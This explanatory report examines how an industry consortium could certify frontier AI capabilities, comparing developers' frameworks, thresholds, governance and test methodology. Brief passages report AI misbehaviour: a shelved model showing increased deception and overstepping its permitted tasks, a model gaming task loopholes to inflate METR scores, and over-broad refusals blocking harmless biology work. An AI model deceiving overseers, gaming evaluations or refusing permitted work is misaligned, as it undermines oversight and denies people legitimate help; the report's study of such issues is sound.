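# A shared certification scheme for AI capabilities: how an industry consortium could form, and why developers resist it

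## What would an AI capability certificate say, and who would issue it?

An AI capability certificate is a formal statement, from someone other than the developer, about what an AI model can do or how well its developer has dealt with the resulting dangers. The idea concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, though people dispute where that line falls. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, which can write software, analyse data and answer scientific questions. Some of the same skills would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test their models for hazardous skills before release, and several have published frameworks, which are company rules for running the tests and acting on the results. Each company writes its own framework and judges its own models against it. Under a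 shared scheme, several competitors would use the same tests, criteria and certificates.

### From a test score to a safeguard

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and performance report published with the model, reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

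That score means little until someone decides what should follow from it. Anthropic counts any score at or above the expert average as notable, then considers it alongside other results. On two longer tasks, which ask for a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 mark. On a test of getting orders past DNA-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic uses these results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the level of capability at which a framework requires further safeguards or review. The relevant threshold, CB-1, is reached if a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, it filters conversations in real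 time, controls who may get an exemption, rewards people who report ways around the filters, and secures the trained model against theft.

Deciding whether a model's scores put it over a threshold takes judgment. Anthropic states outright in the card's summary that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but writes in the body that full confidence is difficult and that it counts such models as over the threshold out of caution. A company can publish both statements, but a certifier would have to choose one or create a category for models that nobody can confidently place on either side of the threshold.

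Opinion matters even more at the next threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic had experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, but still restricted access to its riskier biology skills. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much that conclusion depends on labour-intensive evaluations. Because the chemists disagreed so much, a second certifier with a different panel might well reach a different conclusion.

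The same chain can delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

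OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

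The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, describes a simpler method for weaker models. If a new model scores consistently below one that the developer already considers safe, that comparison may be enough. Stronger models need a test of a specific skill that experts think amateurs lack and would need to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding method is a simulation, in which novices attempt a long stretch of the task with and without the model and the testers measure the difference.

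### Standards, certificates and accreditation

In the examples so far, one company wrote the criteria, ran most of the tests and announced the verdict. In an ordinary product market, several organisations share this work. For an electric kettle, a committee of manufacturers, engineers and public bodies typically writes the standard, a published document of requirements such as a maximum handle temperature and an automatic switch-off. A laboratory tests a sample kettle. Checking the kettle against the standard is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". If the kettle passes, an independent body can issue a certification, a formal third-party statement that the product meets the criteria. An accreditation body does not assess kettles itself,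 but attests that the laboratory and the certifier are competent, impartial and consistent.

Each of these roles has its own standard. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17065 for product certification and 17011 for accreditation. A scheme is the full arrangement of objects to be assessed, requirements and methods. Its owner does not have to run it, so a trade association can own a scheme and let other bodies issue the certificates.

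Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user can certify it. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product makes a declaration, even if it hired and controlled a consultant to do the checking. A customer that inspects a product before buying it is a second party.

By that measure, even a thorough system card is a declaration. Outside evaluators already do some of a certifier's work, but they do not issue certificates. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR gave an opinion on how far the model could speed up or automate AI research. It did not attest that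 the model met a stated requirement, because no common requirement exists.

### Three things a certificate could state

A certificate for a frontier model could cover the model's capabilities, the safeguards around it, or the developer's conduct. People who call for "certification" do not always say which they mean, and each requires different evidence.

A capability certificate would record whether a model can do some dangerous thing. Showing that it cannot is harder, since testers who fail to bring out a skill may not have tried hard enough. Training can also hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused enough biology questions to lower its scores, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without the trained refusals. A certificate might therefore report results from a version that customers cannot buy.

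A kettle maker wants its kettles to pass certification, but a high score for a frontier model can be both a selling point and a warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 explains why the company limits access to advanced biology, and elsewhere reports that the model leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design, which a drug company and a biosecurity official would view very differently.

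A certifier attests that something meets a requirement, but a score of 0.58 is only a measurement and is not in itself a pass or a fail. The scheme has to set the requirement, for instance that a model stays below CB-1, or that any model above CB-1 carries certain protections. Developers would care a good deal about the wording. One can infer from their incentives, though the companies have not said this, that a developer gains from high scores on the tests its customers read and saves money when its models score low on hazard tests.

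A safeguard certificate would state that a model's protections are adequate for what it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two would therefore have the same capability certificate but different safeguard certificates.

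Safeguards also change faster than models do. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. The filters had been stopping too much harmless work, and the company kept blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but a certificate issued at launch would have described filters that Anthropic no longer ran. A usable certificate would need a version number and an expiry date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them fails. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

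A process certificate would cover whether the developer tests at the right moments, keeps its assessors apart from the team that builds the model, guards its systems against theft, and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Businesses know this form from the ISO standards for management systems, such as those for information security. Brundage and colleagues favour judging the whole company because a model can do harm inside the developer's own systems without ever reaching a customer, which a test of the released product would miss. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for now.

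A process certificate is attractive because it outlasts any single model. This is also a weakness, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a customer would be wrong to treat the certificate as an assessment of the product.

### Who would use it

Developers would apply for the certificates, and they currently hold most of the evidence. Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio supply tests or run them. Governments also have testers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does some of this testing, according to 李's Chinese-language news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

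Business customers want to know whether they can build on a model without taking on its risks, and few could repeat a virology evaluation themselves. Insurers must decide whether to cover harm from AI or exclude it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests about such exclusions and to make audits part of public purchasing requirements. Regulators need proof that companies obey the law. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

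One certificate is unlikely to serve everyone who would rely on it. An insurer pricing a policy may care most about the developer's process, and a hospital may care most about the safeguards on the version it uses. A government tester worried about weapons wants to know what the model can do without safeguards.

### What a consortium would have to settle

A consortium is a group of independent organisations, often competitors, that pool money and work for a common purpose. AI companies already belong to some. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that identifies good practice, supports research and helps its members share information. Its mandates do not include certifying models. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to write common specifications for checking AI systems. Appia's members include chip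 designers, manufacturers and certifiers.

A self-regulatory organisation has more power than that. It is funded by an industry and writes and enforces that industry's rules, often under a government agency. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is also the reported model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

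Whichever form they choose, the members must first agree on scope. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, a definition that would include companies that a stricter one would exclude. Members must also decide whether the scheme covers models that developers use only in-house.

The scheme then needs tests and a way to retire them. ExploitBench stopped being informative about Astra once the model reached 100%, and Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a good score means a working virus. Thresholds will be harder to agree on than tests. A numerical threshold such as 0.80 is easy to apply but may measure the wrong thing. Honest assessors could disagree about whether a model meets a description such as CB-1, even though it names the real danger.

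Funding and voting rules can affect who controls a certification scheme. If each developer pays for its own assessment, it can shop for a lenient assessor, so Brundage and colleagues ask for standard terms of engagement and research into other ways of paying. The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes members, who help write and approve a scheme's rules, from participants, who only operate under them. A small developer, or one that lets anyone download its models, could be only a participant, bound by thresholds that larger rivals chose.

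Penalties would be a new consortium's weakest point. The issuer can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but neither step has legal force of its own. Nemko Digital, whose parent group is a founding member of Appia, stresses that conformity with Appia's specifications is a technical result, not a legal status. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, whereas an AI developer that lost its certificate could keep selling the model unless a law or a customer's contract prevented it.

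## How do developers' own evaluation frameworks differ?

A consortium that wanted one set of thresholds would have to start from the ones its members already apply. Six large American developers have published frameworks, and some jurisdictions now require one by law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recently revised, with version 3.4 in effect since 8 July. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced a 2025 framework in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

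The companies do not agree on which dangers to watch for.

| Developer | Risk areas with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment together with automated AI research |
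| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
| xAI | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons; loss of control |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only subject on all six lists. Cyberattack is missing from Anthropic's list, so the hacking results that led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic does put cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, but no threshold in its policy requires them.

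A single company's lists of serious risks can differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is not a tracked category in its *Preparedness Framework*. A consortium asking OpenAI for its list of serious risks would therefore have to specify which framework it meant.

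### Biological weapons under six sets of rules

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-1 refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. To reach CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require. Footnotes add that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that it might otherwise need hundreds of specialists, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

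In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the non-novel threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the novel threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

If Anthropic had decided the other way about Mythos 5.2, it would have had to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. The policy would not have required it to stop training or withhold the model. In a separate column, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Developers would have to argue convincingly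 that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security close to SL4, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND that is meant to hold off most operations by leading state hackers.

OpenAI also separates known weapons from new ones, and its threshold for known weapons is close to Anthropic's. A model reaches the High level if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer a dangerous agent from start to finish with no human involved. Anthropic's biology thresholds don't cover this kind of automation.

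OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in the duties they set themselves than in how they define the thresholds. A model that helped a skilled team design a new pathogen might well cross the upper threshold at both companies. OpenAI could not continue developing it without adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would have to widen its filters and produce a set of policy recommendations, though it could do more.

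Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Version 3.1 adds a further category, Tracked Capability Levels, which the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts as an improvement. In the previous version, from September 2025, the critical level for weapons depended on how much a model would help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. A gifted biologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but would not be a novice in OpenAI's sense, which depends on training.

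Meta starts by defining catastrophic outcomes, then considers whether a model would help bring one about. Under its 2025 framework, Meta was to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to such an outcome and the company could not reduce the risk. If the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta could keep developing it but was not to release it.

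Microsoft looks for "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking to develop and use such a weapon. Its headline definition does not specify the person's training or budget. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed for its deployed system to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. That figure measures refusals, so a model could know a great deal of dangerous virology and still pass. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI and two other companies failing grades for safety.

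If all six companies had a model that scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, as Mythos 5.1 did, they would probably interpret the score differently. Anthropic would call it notable and weigh it with other evidence about CB-1. OpenAI would probably treat it as evidence for the High level, and both companies would release the model with safeguards. A score so far above the expert average might trigger an alert at Google DeepMind, which runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Microsoft would probably look more closely, since its framework uses benchmark results to decide which models need a deeper assessment. Meta could conclude little from a multiple-choice score until someone had connected it to a scenario. Under xAI's 2025 criterion, the score would not matter if the finished product refused to answer.

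So the same result would probably lead to similar precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps at Google DeepMind, but the six companies would not all have the same duty to act. The result would also depend on how hard each company had tried to bring out the model's best performance and what tools it had given the model.

Companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, so a model's assessed risk does not fall because a rival has released something similar. Meta's 2025 test was whether a model would *uniquely* enable a scenario, which depends on what else is available. Two companies could therefore agree on every fact about a model's biology skills and still disagree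 about whether it had crossed the risk threshold. Members of a shared scheme would need to agree on a baseline before they debated scores.

### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about training and release. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or an appointee decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Microsoft's first framework, from February 2025, left the final decision to its executive officers or their delegates. An analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new governance section thin and the framework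 still dependent on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Some companies have committed more firmly than others to halting development. METR compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight set conditions for doing so. Those eight include the policies of five companies compared here, but not xAI's. METR reviewed older versions of the policies, and Anthropic has since rewritten its conditions.

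A November 2026 decision about automated AI research shows how much discretion the decision-makers have. Anthropic counts its threshold for such research as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine).

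Anthropic concluded that it had met this threshold. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this particular model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner notes, the two statements can both be true, because the policy covers progress that Anthropic observes *or expects*. But a certifier that tested only Mythos 5.2 would have had no reason to announce that the company had crossed one of its own thresholds.

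OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty staying within the tasks the model had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

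This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercial product, but weaker evidence that capability thresholds can. Deception and overstepping instructions do not fit neatly into any of the three tracked categories, and Jain referred to company standards for alignment, not to a hazardous skill. GPT-6.1 Astra might have easily qualified for a certificate that covered only biology and cybersecurity.

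### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, tied each level of capability to required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment, which did not depend on what anyone else did, remained in later versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

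Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, removed that unconditional promise. The company now divides its policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone. It argues that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

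The argument has some force, but it also conveniently lets Anthropic drop the most demanding obligation in its old policy. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would give a rival an advantage, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case. The new policy does contain conditional promises. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

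Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause for any reason, and in November it used that freedom. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

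Anthropic took these burdensome steps nine months after dropping the promise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. His remark also suggests that Anthropic would find it hard to show the clear lead that its strictest conditional promise depends on. A voluntary delay may reduce risk as much as a required one, but competitors and customers cannot rely on it in their plans because Anthropic can end it at any time.

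Anthropic can change its policy without rewriting it as extensively as it did in February. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page in early December 2026. It was the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions since the previous report to two of the four thresholds, those for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

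Many of these revisions have sensible explanations. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The reasoning is plausible, and few people would worry about a three-day delay, but Anthropic was extending a deadline that it had itself missed.

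More awkwardly, in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, its precautions against model theft, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question. That may be right, but an independent standards committee would at least have made the company argue the point before the change took effect.

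OpenAI's process is similar. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI has also committed to reconsidering the framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024 and issued the latest without a press release. METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks it compared, so each of those companies has kept the right to revise its framework.

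### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does less

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

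Those conditions impose some constraint, since a public announcement would invite scrutiny. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. A company under commercial pressure may easily believe that one more model adds little to an existing danger, and if several companies act on that belief in turn, the total danger can grow substantially.

Anthropic allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which a developer argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other systems already create, but it has no clause that lowers a particular safeguard in response to a competitor. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe how its rivals compare, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and obtain explicit approval from the board and the Trust. These requirements make approval harder than for an ordinary release, but still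 possible. Google DeepMind, in its February 2025 version, wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In 2025, a rival's release could by itself make a scenario less "unique" to Meta's model, so Meta needed no separate clause about competitors.

Anthropic has also made promises that work in the opposite direction. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall efforts, and to delay its own work until it does. It may never have such evidence, and it concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether the condition applies.

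A shared certificate could supply some of the missing information. If a certifier had examined each developer's safeguards against the same criteria, Anthropic would find it much harder to say it didn't know what safeguards its rivals had, and OpenAI would find it harder to claim that a rival had no comparable protections if the certificate showed otherwise. An accurate certificate could also show that a rival's safeguards were poor, which under the present frameworks might give the other developers an excuse to relax theirs. To prevent this, a consortium would need to set a minimum that members had to keep whatever outsiders did.

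### What a company would give up

The largest loss for a developer would be the power to settle borderline cases alone. When experts disagree about whether a model has reached CB-2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer currently decide after weighing the evidence. Under common thresholds, an assessor who answered to several competing companies would take part in that decision. The members would also have to agree on changes that a single board can currently approve. Arguments about a rival's conduct would carry less weight.

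A shared scheme could do harm by making thresholds slower to amend. Anthropic has revised its automated-research threshold twice since February because readers and staff kept finding cases that the wording did not handle. In one such case, overall AI progress was steady but would have been much slower without AI's help. In July the company decided that this would not count. A committee of rivals might have spent months on the same point, leaving a faulty definition in force. A shared scheme would probably need an emergency procedure for correcting a threshold, and a rule to stop members from using that procedure whenever a result was inconvenient.

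A company could also lose some of the advantage of being visibly more careful than its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies became much more interested in those practices. If every company held the same certificate, fewer recruits might notice a difference. Amodei would presumably welcome that, since he says he wants others to copy Anthropic, but Anthropic would have one less reason to stay ahead.

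A company could keep much of its own framework under a shared scheme. If members adopted a common threshold for biological weapons, Google DeepMind could still watch for manipulation, and OpenAI could still shelve a model for deception. Members could set stricter thresholds than the scheme required and run their own private tests. They could choose how to protect a model, provided that the protection worked. They would not have to publish their training methods, or to release a model once it was certified.

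The two biology thresholds would be a reasonable place to start, because Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish known weapons from new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade group, recognises the same distinction in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which warns that AI could lower the barriers to creating known or even novel biological threats. Members would still have to agree on how much training the user has, what resources are available, and which year's tools form the baseline, but they would not have to agree on every risk that frontier AI might pose.

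The form the agreement should take is less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats predefined thresholds as essential to every framework. Anthropic keeps its thresholds but no longer tries to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed one, or exactly which protections must follow. It wants each developer to make a strong argument that its system is safe, and it favours having outsiders judge those arguments, at first standards bodies or auditors and eventually regulators. It admits that under this approach developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A scheme based on fixed tests would make companies easier to compare, while one based on arguments would adapt better to new dangers but depend much more on the reviewers' judgment.

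## What must be fixed before two developers' results can be compared?

Consortium members could agree on every threshold and still reach different verdicts on the same model, because a score also depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an unusually large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software around a model during a test, and 99.9% with another. If a scheme had set the threshold at 80%, Astra would have crossed it only with the second harness.

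### The choices behind a score

A tester first has to identify the exact model, since one product name can cover several versions. In a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is slightly different in ChatGPT's chat than in its other products. The company hosting the model matters too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on two hosts, for instance because one runs it at lower numerical precision.

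Sometimes the connection to a model fails during a test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when the group tested xAI's Grok 4, network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, which the group generally marked as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%.

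Refusals can also lower a score, as they did on Anthropic's biology tests. OpenAI left two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable out of three life-science comparisons because they refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, OpenAI used scores from the less restricted Mythos instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores from models with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Both choices make sense for different readers, but a certifier should not rank one developer's model with safeguards off against another's with safeguards on.

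The harness made such a difference to Astra because it determined what the model retained from earlier requests. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. With the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5% at the low one. With the other, it stayed above 96% at every setting, so fixing the reasoning setting but not the harness would have done little to make results comparable. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard harness is used to compare models under the same plain conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

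Developers must also agree on which tools a model can use. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. A model with web search might find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read every transcript, and marked looked-up answers as wrong.

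Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance, and how much computing to pay for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran models on simulated computer networks and raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget, so the scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. Limits also affected scores on OpenAI's own new hacking test, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

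Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a tester adjusts the instructions until the model does well on a set of questions, then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the adjustments. The International Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and saving the remaining 20–30% for the final run.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can probably complete. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If each developer decided what counted as cheating, the same model could receive either figure.

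### A worked example with invented numbers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, test identical copies of one model on 100 hacking tasks. Their certification scheme requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50%. On each try, the model has a 20% chance of solving any given task.

Alder allows one try per task and reports about 20%, well below the threshold. Birch tests the same model but allows ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so Birch reports about 89% and the model passes. The model would miss the threshold with three tries (49%) and pass with four (59%).

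Neither developer has made an error, and the better rule depends on the type of danger. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, and can keep trying until one does. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may have no quick way to check, and each failure could waste weeks. A scheme might therefore reasonably allow ten tries in cybersecurity and one in laboratory biology. It could also report the cost of a success, as OpenAI recommends. If the model has a 20% chance of success on each try, it needs five tries on average, so at $40 per try, a success costs an average of $200.

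Birch's 89% also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solved 20 of the 100 tasks and never solved the other 80, it would score 20% whether it had one try or ten. A one-try score of 20% is therefore compatible with any ten-try score from 20% to 89%.

Extra attempts raise real models' scores, but by less than they would if all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Under those assumptions, it would have solved 96% within four. A certifier therefore cannot calculate a ten-attempt score from a one-attempt score and has to run the other nine attempts.

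Scores can also differ by chance. Suppose Alder's next model solves 50 of the 100 tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% range extends about twice that in each direction. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If Birch's next model scored 58%, that would not show it was better, because the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 14 points when the runs are independent. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

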